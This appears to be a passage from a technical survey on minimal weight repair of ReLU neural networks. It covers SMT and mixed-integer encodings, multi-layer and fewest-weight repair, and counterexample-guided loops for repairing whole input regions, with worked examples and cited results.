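Listing every combination of ReLU cases is impractical for all but small networks, so Reluplex delays splitting into cases. It gives each ReLU two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and at first doesn't require them to match the ReLU function. It satisfies the linear conditions with the simplex method, the standard algorithm for linear programs, and then corrects the mismatched pairs one by one. It splits a ReLU into its two cases only if repeated corrections don't remove the mismatch.

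For the example with δ = 0.75, the solver might start with no weight changes and set the two hidden outputs to 0.05 and 0, which satisfies the condition on the scores. Neither output matches its sum, since the sums are −5 and 2. Raising w₁ and w₃ to 5.05/7 brings the first sum to 0.05, and setting w₄ to −0.5 brings the second to 0. Both outputs now match their sums, so the solver has found a repair without splitting.

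With δ = 0.7, the first sum is at most 7·0.7 − 5 = −0.1, so that neuron is off and its output is 0. The specification requires that output to be at least 0.05, so no repair exists. The solver can deduce this from the bound, so it again does not need to split. *An SMT-Based Approach for Verifying Binarized Neural Networks* (2020) describes using bounds to fix a neuron in one state as a key ingredient of modern solvers.

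Katz and colleagues found that their solver could ignore many ReLUs in its search, which shrank the search space by a factor of ten or more. The search is still exponential in the worst case, as the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) notes. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) shows that Reluplex is a form of branch and bound, which mixed-integer solvers also use. Its splits are the branches, and its attempts to correct disagreements are a heuristic for finding a counterexample early.

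An SMT solver also accepts conditions joined by "or", so a single query can express watermark removal, where any of nine other labels is acceptable. But the solver then has to split on the labels as well as on the neurons.

### The mixed-integer program

A mixed-integer solver can minimise the weight distance itself, without a binary search. It needs each ReLU in the form of linear inequalities and a variable a that can only be 0 or 1. If x is the neuron's sum, y its output, and l and u are known lower and upper bounds on x, Tjeng and colleagues write y = ReLU(x) as

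y ≥ x, y ≥ 0, y ≤ x − l·(1 − a), y ≤ u·a.

With a = 1, the third condition becomes y ≤ x, which together with y ≥ x forces y = x. With a = 0, the fourth becomes y ≤ 0, so y = 0. In each case the other upper limit on y is too loose to have any effect. This encoding is called "big-M" after the large constants that switch a condition off.

For the bounds, the example needs a cap on the budget. A repair with δ = 1 exists, so nothing larger is of interest. The first hidden neuron's sum then lies between −12 and 2, and the second's between −5 and 9. With y₁ and y₂ for the two hidden outputs, the program is

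minimise M
subject to −M ≤ wᵢ ≤ M for each of the four changes, M ≤ 1,
x₁ = 3w₁ + 4w₃ − 5, x₂ = 3w₂ + 4w₄ + 2,
y₁ ≥ x₁, y₁ ≥ 0, y₁ ≤ x₁ + 12(1 − a₁), y₁ ≤ 2a₁,
y₂ ≥ x₂, y₂ ≥ 0, y₂ ≤ x₂ + 5(1 − a₂), y₂ ≤ 9a₂,
y₁ − y₂ ≥ 0.05, with a₁ and a₂ equal to 0 or 1.

The solver first solves a relaxation in which a₁ and a₂ may take any value between 0 and 1. This is a linear program, and its minimum is never above the true minimum. If its solution gives either variable a fractional value, the solver branches by setting that variable to 0 in one subproblem and to 1 in the other. It discards any subproblem whose lower bound is above the value of the best repair found so far. Here, setting a₁ = 0 makes the program infeasible, and setting a₁ = 1 immediately gives M = 5.05/7.

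How much branching a solver needs depends on how close the relaxation comes to the truth, and this depends on l and u. For the example, the relaxation gives the following lower limits on a minimum that is really 0.721:

| Bounds on the first neuron's sum | Where they come from | Lower limit on M |
|---|---|---|
| −12 to 12 | cap of 1, with the larger figure used on both sides | 0 |
| −12 to 2 | cap of 1 | 0.131 |
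| −10.25 to 0.25 | cap of 0.75 | 0.269 |

With the loosest bounds, the original network counts as already repaired in the relaxed program. According to Tjeng and colleagues, three earlier mixed-integer verifiers used one constant for the bounds on both sides. A better starting repair also helps because it lowers the cap, so a user might first run ordinary training briefly to find one.

For one listed input and an L∞ cap D on the changes, interval arithmetic gives exact bounds on each neuron's sum in the layer that changes. The bounds are the old sum plus or minus D times the sum of the absolute values entering the layer. In later layers, interval arithmetic becomes loose because it ignores that neurons depend on the same changes. Solving two linear programs per neuron, one for each bound, gives tighter results but takes longer. Tjeng and colleagues start with interval arithmetic and use linear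 programs only for neurons whose state is still uncertain. A neuron that is certainly on or certainly off needs no 0-or-1 variable.

One experiment measured the effect of bounds on a digit classifier by checking whether small disturbances of the image could change the label. With all the improvements to the method in use, a query took 3.5 seconds on average and the solver explored about two subproblems. When the bounds were computed for all possible images instead of only the slightly disturbed ones, the averages rose to 58 seconds and 650 subproblems, not counting an hour spent once on computing the bounds. The experiment disturbed inputs rather than weights, but the encoding is the same, so a loose cap on the weight changes should slow the solver in a similar way.

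The big-M relaxation leaves some slack even when the bounds l and u are exact. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (2018) gives the example ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5), with both inputs between 0 and 1. At ⟨1, 0⟩, the true output is 0, and the tightest possible relaxation also gives 0, but the big-M relaxation allows anything up to 0.25 because it uses only the sum of the inputs. Tighter encodings exist, but they are larger, and *Partition-based formulations for mixed-integer optimization of trained ReLU neural networks* (2021) observes that big-M can be faster because it is small. Big-M was still the exact baseline in *Scalable Mixed-Integer Optimization with Neural Constraints via Dual Decomposition* (2025).

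### Counting the variables

Each listed input has its own activation pattern, so the program needs one binary variable per ReLU per input, counting ReLUs from the changed layer onwards. Majd, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Local Repair of Neural Networks Using Optimization*, solved programs of this kind, with the sum of a training loss and the largest weight change as the objective. One of their networks was trained to rotate points in the plane by 45 degrees, and the repair had to keep its outputs inside a given quadrilateral. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each, and they used 200 sample points. Changing the first layer's six weights and three biases therefore takes 200 × 6 = 1,200 binary variables, while changing the second layer takes 600 and changing the output layer takes none.

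The collision-avoidance networks known as ACAS Xu are the standard test case in verification. They have five inputs, six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs and five outputs. Leaving biases aside, the counts for a minimal repair are:

| Layer that may change | Adjustable weights | Binary variables, one input | Binary variables, ten inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| first hidden | 250 | 300 | 3,000 |
| third hidden | 2,500 | 200 | 2,000 |
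| last hidden | 2,500 | 50 | 500 |
| output | 250 | 0 | 0 |

These counts are upper limits, because neurons whose state is already fixed can be left out. By this count, the last hidden layer is the most attractive place to start, because it has ten times as many adjustable weights as the output layer and few ReLUs come after the change.

### What today's verifiers could repair

Before Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex, dedicated tools could handle only about 10 to 20 hidden neurons. Reluplex could handle the 300-neuron ACAS Xu networks, but queries took from seconds to days. In the 2026 contest, three verifiers settled all 186 ACAS Xu queries within the limit of 116 seconds per query. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with an AI coding tool, settled 3,108.

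None of these benchmarks contains repair queries, so any conclusion about repair is an estimate. Parameter count is a poor predictor of whether a verifier can settle a query. α,β-CROWN settled all 18 queries on an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but only 38 of 60 on much smaller classifiers, though that second benchmark deliberately includes queries the verifier had earlier failed to settle in 1,000 seconds. The number of neurons left undecided matters more, and in repair this number grows with both the budget and the list. For example, if an image's pixel values add up to 100, changing every first-layer weight by up to 0.01 can change every hidden neuron's sum by up to 1.

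The new network can also have many inputs. For the hidden layer of Goldberger and colleagues' digit recogniser, it has 784 × 150 = 117,600, whereas ACAS Xu has five, few enough for some verifiers to split the input region instead of the neurons. But with one listed image, the 784 weight changes entering a hidden neuron affect the output only through the total change in that neuron's sum, so 150 unknowns, one per neuron, are enough. With ten images, each neuron has ten such totals, and they constrain one another.

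Repairing an ACAS Xu network on six listed inputs, with the first hidden layer free to change, makes a query of 1,800 ReLUs, or 300 for each input. A fair comparison is a benchmark of image classifiers with seven layers of 250 ReLUs, or 1,750 in all. The best tools settled 152 of its 180 queries, with about 30 seconds for each. Exact minimal repair of a hidden layer therefore looks practical for small networks and a handful of inputs. A hundred inputs would mean 30,000 ReLUs, and feasibility would depend on how many of them the bounds could settle in advance.

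The strongest verifiers mostly combine branching with bound calculations on graphics processors. α,β-CROWN, for example, uses mixed-integer programming only for smaller networks. For larger repairs, a binary search over the size of the weight change with one of these verifiers may therefore be faster than minimising the change directly with a mixed-integer solver, even though the search needs about ten verifier calls.

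A user can check that a repair works by running the new network on the listed inputs, but this doesn't show that no smaller change would work. That claim depends on the verifier's "no" answers, and verifiers do make mistakes. In the contest's main track, α,β-CROWN had one result marked as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample, on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples. The fourth-placed tool had 94 such results. One longer-term goal that Ladner and colleagues name is to require solvers to support each "no" with a proof that another program can check.

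## Changing several layers, or as few weights as possible

Every method so far frees the weights of one layer and holds the rest fixed. Freeing both layers of the running example shows why. As before, let w₁ and w₃ be the changes to the weights entering the first hidden neuron, and w₂ and w₄ the changes to those entering the second. Let c₁ and c₂ be the changes to the weights from the first hidden neuron to the two outputs, and c₃ and c₄ the changes to those from the second. On ⟨3, 4⟩ the margin becomes

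(2 + c₁ − c₂)·ReLU(3w₁ + 4w₃ − 5) − (2 − c₃ + c₄)·ReLU(3w₂ + 4w₄ + 2).

When the second neuron is on, expanding the last term gives terms that multiply two unknowns, such as 3·c₃·w₂. Splitting on the ReLU cases doesn't remove these terms, and the exchange of weights and inputs can't handle them.

Two repairs that each produce a tie show that the problem isn't a linear program when both layers can change. One changes only the last layer, with c₃ = 1 and c₄ = −1, and brings both weights leaving the second neuron to 0. The other changes only the hidden layer, with w₂ = w₄ = −2/7, and brings the second neuron's value to 0. In a linear program, the average of two solutions is always a solution. Averaging these repairs halves each change, which gives the second neuron a value of 1 and outgoing weights of −0.5 and 0.5. The margin is then −1, so the average isn't a repair. The first neuron stays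 off throughout and the second neuron's sum never goes below 0, so the failure comes only from multiplying the second neuron's value by its outgoing weights.

Mixed-integer linear programs fail as well. With a safety gap of 0.1 and an L∞ budget of δ, the best plan turns the second neuron off and the first one on, and the smallest δ solves

(2 + 2δ)·(7δ − 5) = 0.1,

which gives δ = (√14540 − 20)/140 ≈ 0.7184. This number is irrational. A linear program whose coefficients are fractions has a fraction as its minimum, and so does a mixed-integer linear program, so neither can encode this problem exactly with the network's own weights.

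Changing k layers at once produces products of up to k unknown weights, which take the repair problem into ∃ℝ, a complexity class that contains NP. Most repair tools avoid these products. *Safe Robot Learning in Assistive Devices through Neural Network Repair* (2023) attributes the non-convexity of the full problem to the products and the ReLUs, and its tool, NNRepLayer, changes one layer of a controller at a time.

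### What extra layers can gain

Allowing more layers to change can never raise the true minimum because, as Evans and Tanner point out, a repair can leave the extra layers unchanged. In the running example, the minimum falls only slightly, from 0.7214 when only the hidden layer can change to 0.7184 when both layers can.

Repairing a network by changing only one layer can require a much larger change than spreading the repair over several. For example, a chain of two weights, both equal to 1, multiplies its input by 1. Making it multiply by 4 requires raising one weight by 3 or both weights by 1, because 2 × 2 = 4. In a chain of ten such weights, raising every weight by about 0.15 is enough, which gives an L2 distance of about 0.47, compared with 3 for changing a single weight.

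Evans and Tanner saw the same trend in a ten-layer network without activation functions, where the output still depends on products of weights from different layers. They changed the label of one training point and retrained layers 1 to k with a penalty on changes to the weights. The total weight change shrank as k grew.

They found no closed formula for the minimum over several layers, but their lower bound m/(√2·L) still applies if L covers all the free weights together. On one image, the classifier ResNet18 had a margin of 2.55 and an estimated L of about 564, so changing the label requires moving the weights an L2 distance of at least 0.0032. When they pruned the network by setting some weights to zero, the label first changed at a distance of 0.091, almost 30 times the bound. The minimum for that image lies between these two distances if the estimate of L is right. They estimated L from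 the slope at the current weights, but the slope may be steeper nearby.

### 3M-DNN: one small problem for each part

Refaeli and Katz built a tool, 3M-DNN, that changes several layers without ever handing a solver a product of unknowns. It cuts the network into parts at one or more hidden layers, which they call separation layers. With one separation layer, the procedure is:

1. Run the network on each listed input and record the values at the separation layer.
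2. Propose a shift, which is an amount to add to each of these values.
3. Find the smallest change to a single layer of the first part that makes it produce the shifted values.
4. Find the smallest change to a single layer of the second part that makes the final output meet the specification, taking the shifted values as input.
5. Combine the two costs, by adding them for L1 or taking the larger for L∞, and keep the result if it is the cheapest so far.
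6. Propose another shift, and continue until time runs out.

Fixing the values at the separation layer splits the repair into two independent problems. The first part of the network must produce these values and the second takes them as input, so each is a single-layer problem of the kind Goldberger and colleagues solve with a verifier.

Any repair the tool returns is valid if the single-layer method is sound. The repair may not be minimal, because there are infinitely many possible shifts and the tool tries only some of them. The tool also applies the same shift to every listed input, so it misses repairs that move the hidden values of two inputs in different directions.

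Each coordinate of a shift is a whole multiple of a step size ε, so the possible shifts form a grid. Refaeli and Katz tried three ways of searching it. Random search, the baseline, picks grid points at random. Greedy search starts from no shift, computes how much the weights must change for each neighbouring point, moves to the point that needs the smallest change, and repeats. With a separation layer of 20 neurons, each point has 40 neighbours, since each coordinate can go up or down by one step.

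Greedy search can get stuck because the cost isn't a convex function of the shift, so the search may have to pass through higher-cost repairs to reach a lower-cost one. Monte Carlo tree search, which is also used in Go programs, is meant to avoid this. It builds a tree in which each branch is one step on the grid. In each round, it follows the tree to a promising leaf, adds a new point there, takes random steps from there to a set depth, and uses the costs it finds to update its estimates for all the points along the path.

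### The toy example, checked

Refaeli and Katz illustrate the method on a network with one input, three hidden layers of two neurons each, and two outputs. The input feeds two chains of neurons that stay separate through the third hidden layer. For the input 1, the first chain multiplies by 1, 0.01 and 1000, giving 10, and the second multiplies by 1, 100 and 0.01, giving 1. The first output is the sum of these two values and the second is minus their sum, so the scores are 11 and −11. The specification requires the score for label 2 to exceed the score for label 1 by at least 0.1.

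Changing any single hidden layer can't achieve this. The third hidden layer's values are never negative, so the first score can't fall below 0, and the second score is always the negative of the first. The smallest single-layer repair is therefore in the output layer. Its L1 distance is 2.21, which is the gap of 22.1 divided by the larger hidden value, 10.

To modify two layers, Refaeli and Katz separate the network at the second hidden layer and propose shifting the first chain's value there from 0.01 to 0. This is a change of 0.01, and it removes the 10 from both scores, leaving 1 and −1. Changing the second chain's weight to the second output from −1 to 1.1 adds 2.1, for a total change of 2.11. They note that another separation layer or another shift might do better, which readers can check using the edge weights in their figure.

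| Layers changed | Changes | L1 distance |
|---|---|---|
| output | first chain to first output: 1 to −1.21 | 2.21 |
| second hidden, output | first chain: 0.01 to 0; second chain to second output: −1 to 1.1 | 2.11 |
| second hidden, third hidden, output | first chain: 0.01 to 0; second chain: 0.01 to 0.02; second chain to second output: −1 to 1.05 | 2.07 |
| third hidden, output | second chain: 0.01 to 0; first chain to first output: 1 to −1.01 | 2.02 |

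Raising one weight into the third hidden layer by 0.01 brings the total down to 2.07. This doubles the second chain's value to 2, so a smaller change in the output weight is enough for the safety gap of 0.1.

But changing a different pair of layers gives a smaller total. Removing the smaller chain instead of the larger one leaves the scores at 10 and −10, and the total is 2.02. The tool can't find this repair with the example's separation layer, because it can change only one layer per part and both changed layers are in the second part. It could find the repair if the network were separated at the third hidden layer. No repair can have a much smaller total. The second score can win only if at least one chain's weight to the second output exceeds its weight to the first, and these weights start at −1 and 1 respectively, so the total must be more than 2.

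### Tests on handwritten digits

The main tests used a digit recogniser with six hidden layers of 20 ReLUs each, L∞ distance and a grid step of 0.5. The first test compared the three searches on 100 repairs of one misclassified image and 100 repairs of two. The network was split at its fourth hidden layer, and each repair was allowed 1,000 seconds. The second test compared greedy two-layer repair with repair of the last layer alone, on 2,000 problems with one image and 2,000 with two.

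| Problems | Method | Average change | Average accuracy after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with one image | random | 0.1520 | 68.7% |
| | greedy | 0.0133 | 94.3% |
| | tree search | 0.0139 | 94.3% |
| 100 with two images | random | 0.1970 | 63.0% |
| | greedy | 0.0463 | 92.5% |
| | tree search | 0.0478 | 92.6% |
| 2,000 with one image | greedy, two layers | 0.0305 | 93.97% |
| | last layer only | 0.0307 | 93.94% |
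| 2,000 with two images | greedy, two layers | 0.0459 | 91.78% |
| | last layer only | 0.0464 | 91.63% |

Random search did badly because most grid points are far from the starting point and so require large changes. Greedy search and tree search did about equally well, so greedy search getting stuck doesn't seem to have been the main problem.

Refaeli and Katz describe the two-layer method as superior to last-layer repair, but the average gain was under 1% for one image and about 1% for two. The largest change over the 2,000 one-image problems fell somewhat more, from 0.1875 to 0.1699. Greedy search begins with no shift, where the two-layer problem is the same as last-layer repair, so the method should do at least roughly as well. The smallest and largest changes in their results are all multiples of 1/1024 after rounding, which suggests that the underlying binary search stopped at a tolerance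 of about 0.001, five times the average gain for one image.

(The published accuracy range for the two-layer repairs of one image has a minimum of 95.65% and a maximum of 58.56%. The two figures are evidently swapped, since last-layer repair gave 58.5% and 95.62%.)

These results are weak evidence of how much a true two-layer minimum would save. The search changed only the last layer of each part, and its step of 0.5 is too coarse to include a shift like the toy example's −0.01. The 1,000 seconds available would also be too short to check all 40 neighbours of the starting point if each took even half a minute. The comparison also leaves out repairs of a single hidden layer, which in the running example are smaller than last-layer repairs.

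Refaeli and Katz used the verifier Marabou to solve both small problems. When changes are restricted to the last layer of each part, these problems are linear programs, so a faster version could have tried many more shifts.

They also ran the tool once with three free layers, giving it an hour to correct one image. It found a change of 0.251, which left the network 88.6% accurate. This change is larger than any of the 2,000 single-image repairs to the last layer, although the true three-layer minimum can't exceed the last-layer minimum for the same image. The search therefore ended far from the minimum, unless this image was unusually hard to correct.

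### Searching for the fewest weights

Minimal repair in L0 distance changes as few weights as possible. For a list of inputs, products of unknowns are less of a problem, because a single free weight has no other unknown to multiply, and two free weights multiply each other only if they are in different layers. Choosing which weights to free is the difficult part.

If only the last layer may change, a mixed-integer solver can find the smallest set of weights to change. Each weight change wᵢ gets a variable zᵢ that is 0 or 1, with the condition −K·zᵢ ≤ wᵢ ≤ K·zᵢ for a large constant K. A weight can therefore change only if its zᵢ is 1, and the solver minimises the sum of the z's.

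In *Automated Repair of Neural Networks*, Cohen and Stricman (2022) allow any weights or biases to change and search over sets of these parameters. For each set, a solver looks for new values that satisfy the specification while all other parameters stay fixed. They propose trying all sets of one parameter, then all pairs, and so on. If the solver gives a definite answer for every set it tries, the first size at which it finds a repair is the smallest number of parameters that must change.

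The parameters of a network with n parameters form n(n − 1)/2 pairs and 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty subsets. Cohen and Stricman's smaller test network has 22 parameters, giving 231 pairs and about 4.2 million subsets. Their larger one has 162, giving 13,041 pairs and nearly 6 × 10⁴⁸ subsets. Goldberger and colleagues' digit recogniser has 119,100 weights, giving about 7 billion pairs.

To limit the search, Cohen and Stricman suggest skipping any larger set that includes a set of weights in which the solver has shown there is no repair. For example, if three weights each allow a repair on their own and a fourth doesn't, the solver tests the three pairs among the first three and skips every pair with the fourth. Cohen and Stricman acknowledge that this can miss valid repairs, because changing two weights together may work even when changing one of them alone doesn't.

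The rule is even worse for finding the fewest weights. If the minimum is two or more, every weight fails when changed alone. Every larger set contains a failed weight, so the rule skips them all and the search finds nothing. In the running example, suppose that no weight may move by more than 1.1 and that label 1 must win by 0.1 on ⟨3, 4⟩. Changing any one of the eight weights isn't enough. Changing each of the second hidden neuron's two outgoing weights by 1.025 is enough, but the rule would never test that pair. A safe rule for this purpose would instead skip any set that contains a successful smaller set, since the larger set can't lower the count.

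Cohen and Stricman's counts show that such pairs are common. Their smaller network sorts points in the plane into two classes, and in one experiment it had to give a fixed label throughout two diamond-shaped regions. Changing any one of five of the 22 parameters was enough to achieve this, and 95 pairs include at least one of those five. But the solver found repairs for 119 pairs, so in at least 24 of them neither parameter was enough alone. The pruning rule would have tested only the 10 pairs formed from those five parameters.

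The rule makes more sense given that their algorithm, which they present as a sketch, keeps the most accurate repair rather than the one that changes the fewest weights. To favour accurate repairs, they also required the network to label at least a given number of training points correctly. For the first region alone, the best repair with one free parameter lowered accuracy from 99.5% to 86.9%, while the best with two kept it at 99.3%. The L0 minimum was one, but that repair would have produced about 18 times as many errors as the best repair with two.

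They compared the search with a retraining loop that could change every weight. The loop checked the network with a solver, added 200 points from the required region and 200 from the original data, retrained, and repeated these steps up to 20 times.

| Network and requirement | Accuracy after retraining | Best accuracy from the search | Free parameters in the best repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 parameters, first region | 97.3% | 99.3% | 2 |
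| 22 parameters, second region | 96.4% | 99.3% | 1 |
| 22 parameters, both | 94.6% | 97.4% | 2 |
| 162 parameters, first region | 97.4% | 99.5% | 1 |
| 162 parameters, second region | 97.8% | 99.8% | 1 |
| 162 parameters, both | 96.1% | 99.6% | 2 |

The search scored better every time, but the comparison favours it because each of its figures is the best of dozens or hundreds of trials, chosen by the same accuracy measure, while the loop ran once per requirement and was barely tuned. The loop took a few tens of seconds at most, while the search could take tens of thousands. Part of that time comes from requiring the repair to hold over a whole region, because the inputs are then unknown too, and free weights in the first layer multiply them. Cohen and Stricman used Z3, a general-purpose SMT solver whose method for such products can take time doubly exponential in the number of variables.

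For both regions on the larger network, they tested only 45 of the 13,041 pairs of parameters, formed from the five parameters that worked best alone for each region. Of these pairs, 33 allowed a repair. Ranking parameters by how well they worked alone was therefore a useful shortcut, but it can't prove that a repair changes the fewest weights possible.

*NNrepair* (2021) avoids the search by scoring the weights first. In its worked example, a hidden neuron is on for a misclassified input when it should be off. The two weights entering the neuron get defect scores of 2.0 and 2.81, so the method lets the solver change only the second. The neuron's sum is 0.875 + 2.75δ, where δ is the change to that weight. The solver returns δ = −0.4, which also satisfies conditions from inputs that the network already handled correctly. A change of about −0.32 would have been enough to turn the neuron off.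 Choosing one weight by its score leaves a single easy query, but if that query fails, changing another weight or a pair of weights might still have worked.

Choosing neurons at random is less reliable. *Certifiably-correct Control Policies for Safe Learning and Adaptation in Assistive Robotics* (2023) reports 35 attempts to repair a controller by changing 10 randomly chosen neurons in a hidden layer of 64. Each attempt was given 30 minutes, compared with six hours for repairing the whole layer, and some choices allowed no repair. There are about 150 billion ways to choose 10 neurons from 64. To find a small set without trying them all, the paper adds the L1 norm of the weight change to the objective of the whole-layer repair, so that the solver would leave most weights unchanged.

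## Repairing every input in a region

Most of the methods so far start from a list of inputs, but a region contains infinitely many points, too many to list. Restricting the inputs to digital images doesn't help much. If each of 784 pixels can go up one brightness level, go down one or stay the same, there are 3⁷⁸⁴ images, or about 10³⁷⁴. Checking only a sample can leave counterexamples elsewhere in the region.

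*A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) formulates region repair as an optimisation problem with infinitely many constraints, one for each point in the region. Often only a few of these constraints determine how large the repair must be, and the difficulty is finding them.

### Repair, verify, add a counterexample

Goldberger and colleagues proposed a loop in which a verifier finds the inputs that matter:

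1. Start a list with one known counterexample.
2. Find the minimal repair of the original network for the inputs on the list.
3. Ask a complete verifier whether the repaired network meets the specification throughout the region.
4. If it does, stop. If not, add the verifier's counterexample to the list and go back to step 2.

In the running example, suppose label 1 must win by 0.1 throughout the square of side 0.2 centred on ⟨3, 4⟩. Only the last layer may change, and the distance is L∞. The first hidden neuron is off everywhere in the square, and the second has a value h between 1.7 and 2.3. If w₃ and w₄ are the changes to the two weights leaving the second neuron, the margin is h·(w₃ − w₄ − 2).

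The loop starts from ⟨3, 4⟩, where h = 2. As before, the minimal repair has size 1.025, and it makes the margin 0.05·h. At the corner ⟨2.9, 4.1⟩, where h = 1.7, the margin is only 0.085, so the verifier returns that corner as a counterexample. The minimal repair for both inputs has size 1 + 0.05/1.7 ≈ 1.029. It gives a margin of at least 0.1 whenever h is at least 1.7, so the verifier finds no more counterexamples and the loop stops.

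### Why the answer is minimal

Let c(S) be the size of the smallest repair for a set of inputs S, and let R be the whole region. If S is a list of inputs from R, any repair for R also repairs S, so c(S) ≤ c(R). The loop stops when a repair of size c(S) works on all of R, so c(R) ≤ c(S). Therefore c(S) = c(R), and the repair is minimal for the whole region.

The proof depends on three conditions:

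- **The repair step finds a true minimum.** If it can overshoot by up to τ, the final answer can also be up to τ above the minimum.
- **The verifier's final proof is correct.** An incomplete verifier may give neither a proof nor a counterexample and leave the loop stuck.
- **Every round frees the same weights and measures distance from the original network.** Repairing the previous round's network instead can still give a valid repair, but it may not be the closest one to the original.

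If a user halts the loop early, the size of the latest minimal repair is still a lower bound on the size of any repair for the whole region, because c(S) ≤ c(R) holds in every round. This bound never falls as the list grows. If no repair exists for the list, none exists for the region.

Wurm points out that repair tools often search over continuous weights and round them afterwards. The verifier's last proof then covers only the unrounded network, so the rounded network needs a new check. It also may not be the closest repair among networks with rounded weights.

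### The aircraft experiment

Goldberger and colleagues tried the loop on one of the 45 ACAS Xu networks. A safety rule required the network to advise a weak turn or no turn under certain conditions, and a verifier had already found an input that broke the rule. They allowed changes only to the last layer's weights and measured the size of those changes by L1 distance.

The first two repairs changed one weight each, by about 0.002 and 0.003, and the third changed two, by up to about 0.003. The verifier was still checking the third network when they stopped the run after several days, so they never learned whether it satisfied the rule. If it did, the third repair was minimal. Either way, any last-layer repair for this rule needs an L1 change of at least about 0.003. The counterexamples lay fairly far apart, which suggested to them that the fault was not minor.

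Their method can repair lists of points as well as single points, and the loop extends it to regions, so *PRUNE* (2025) is too harsh in describing it as limited to single points. However, this unfinished run was their only attempt at a region. A repeat would probably get past the third check today, because the best verifiers now resolve the contest's ACAS Xu queries in under two minutes. It is unknown how many more rounds the loop would need.

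### When does the loop stop?

Boetius and colleagues studied whether the loop always stops after finitely many rounds.

| Case | Does the loop always stop? |
|---|---|
| output linear in the input, region a polytope | yes |
| one ReLU or sigmoid neuron, region a box | yes |
| neural network, bounded region | unknown |
| neural network, unbounded region | no |
| verifier that may return any counterexample | no |

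The first four rows assume a verifier that returns the worst counterexample, the input that violates the specification most. For a linear function on a polytope, the worst input is always a corner. The verifier can't return a corner already on the list, because the latest repair satisfies the specification there. A polytope has finitely many corners, so the loop must stop. The proof for a single neuron is similar.

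When a region has few corners, users can list them all at the start instead of running the loop. Boetius and colleagues did this for linear models that predict where a database entry is stored. Each condition covered a range of one number and so had only two corners. At the stricter of two error limits, 72% of the models met their specification after this repair, compared with 58% and 30% for two tools that use the loop. The corner method finds a repair whenever one exists, so the remaining 28% could not be repaired. Listing every corner is infeasible for a box of 784-pixel images, which has about 10²³⁶ corners.

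The corner argument also covers last-layer repair of a ReLU network when all the linear conditions in the specification must hold. The earlier layers don't change, so they divide the region into the same linear pieces in every round, and the worst input is a corner of one of these pieces. The argument doesn't cover the ACAS Xu rule, which allowed several answers. The worst violation of such a rule can lie where two allowed answers tie, and those ties move when the weights change.

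If hidden layers can change, the pieces move, and the worst input can be anywhere in the region. This is why the problem remains open for a neural network on a bounded region. Sotoudeh and Thakur's decoupled networks avoid this difficulty by keeping the pieces fixed, so a list of their corners can replace the region. Boetius and colleagues note that this approach works only for two-dimensional inputs.

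Their example of non-termination on an unbounded region has one parameter θ and two outputs, ReLU(−θ) and ReLU(θ − x), whose sum must be at least 1 for every real x. The repair minimizes ReLU(−θ), which is 0 for every θ ≥ 0. The best θ that works for every x is −1. But the loop can start at a positive θ, receive a counterexample x ≥ θ, raise θ to at least x + 1, and repeat this forever, moving away from −1.

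This cost isn't a weight distance. With a weight distance, no repair in the loop can be larger than c(R), so the weights stay bounded if the region has a repair. The loop can still run forever. Suppose a single weight w = 1 multiplies the input x, and the output must be at most 1 for every x ≥ 0. This requires w ≤ 0. The counterexamples 2, 4 and 8 lower w to 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, and no finite list of counterexamples lowers it to 0.

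Even on a bounded region, the loop can run forever if the verifier may return any counterexample. In another of Boetius and colleagues' examples, θ starts at 0, and θ − x must be at least 0 for every x between 0 and 1. The minimal repair is θ = 1. If the verifier returns 1/6, 1/4, 3/10 and so on, approaching 1/2, each repair raises θ only to the latest counterexample, and θ never passes 1/2. Stopping the loop early gives a valid lower bound on the minimal repair, but the bound never exceeds half the true minimum. If the verifier instead returned the worst input, x = 1, the loop would end after one repair.

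A safety gap solves this problem. Suppose each repair must give the listed inputs a margin of at least μ, but the verifier reports only inputs with a margin below 0. A new counterexample can't be too close to any listed input, because the margin can fall from μ to below 0 only over some minimum distance. A bounded region has room for only finitely many points that far apart, so the loop stops whichever counterexamples the verifier picks. This assumes that some repair gives the whole region a margin of μ, which keeps the weights bounded. The result lies between the minimum for a gap of 0 and the minimum for a gap of μ. In the last example, a gap of 0.1 allows at most ten counterexamples and leaves θ between 1 and 1.1.

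### How the loop performs in practice

Boetius and colleagues tested the loop on 34 ACAS Xu networks that broke a different safety rule, and on a digit recogniser that had to keep its answers under small disturbances. The loop usually needed fewer rounds when the verifier searched for the worst counterexample. But each search took longer, so in most cases the loop ran faster with a verifier that stopped at the first counterexample it found. For the digit recogniser, the loop ran faster still when it looked for counterexamples by gradient descent, which was about ten times as fast as the verifier, and called the verifier only when gradient descent found none.

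These repairs had to satisfy the specification by a margin of 0.0001, which may be part of why the loop stopped in practice. They show that the loop can finish on ACAS Xu networks, but they provide little evidence about minimal weight changes, because the repair step minimised training error instead of weight distance.

The same limits apply to repairing controllers. *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (2024) applies the loop to controllers that learn by trial and error, and notes that the result is safe if the loop stops, but that the loop may not stop. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) proves that its own procedure stops, but assumes a finite number of time steps and finite sets of constraints.

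### Giving the solver the whole region

An alternative to the loop is to put the region into the query itself:

there are new weights θ′ such that, for all x in the region, N(x; θ′) meets the specification.

Each choice of weights can have different counterexamples, so searching for a single counterexample, as in ordinary verification, doesn't work here. Theorists believe that this form of problem is harder than verification. But statements of this kind about real numbers are decidable, so a suitable solver always finishes given enough time. With a budget added to the query, a binary search over the budget would find the minimal region repair.

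Cohen and Stricman gave Z3 queries of this form, without a budget. They ran 107 queries on their network of 162 parameters, freeing one parameter at a time, with a limit of 600 seconds per query. Z3 found 48 repairs, proved in 44 cases that none existed, and ran out of time on 15. They also tried to remove the "for all" algebraically before solving, but this was too slow even for their small networks. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters, so the loop is the more realistic choice there.

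### Reusing the previous proof

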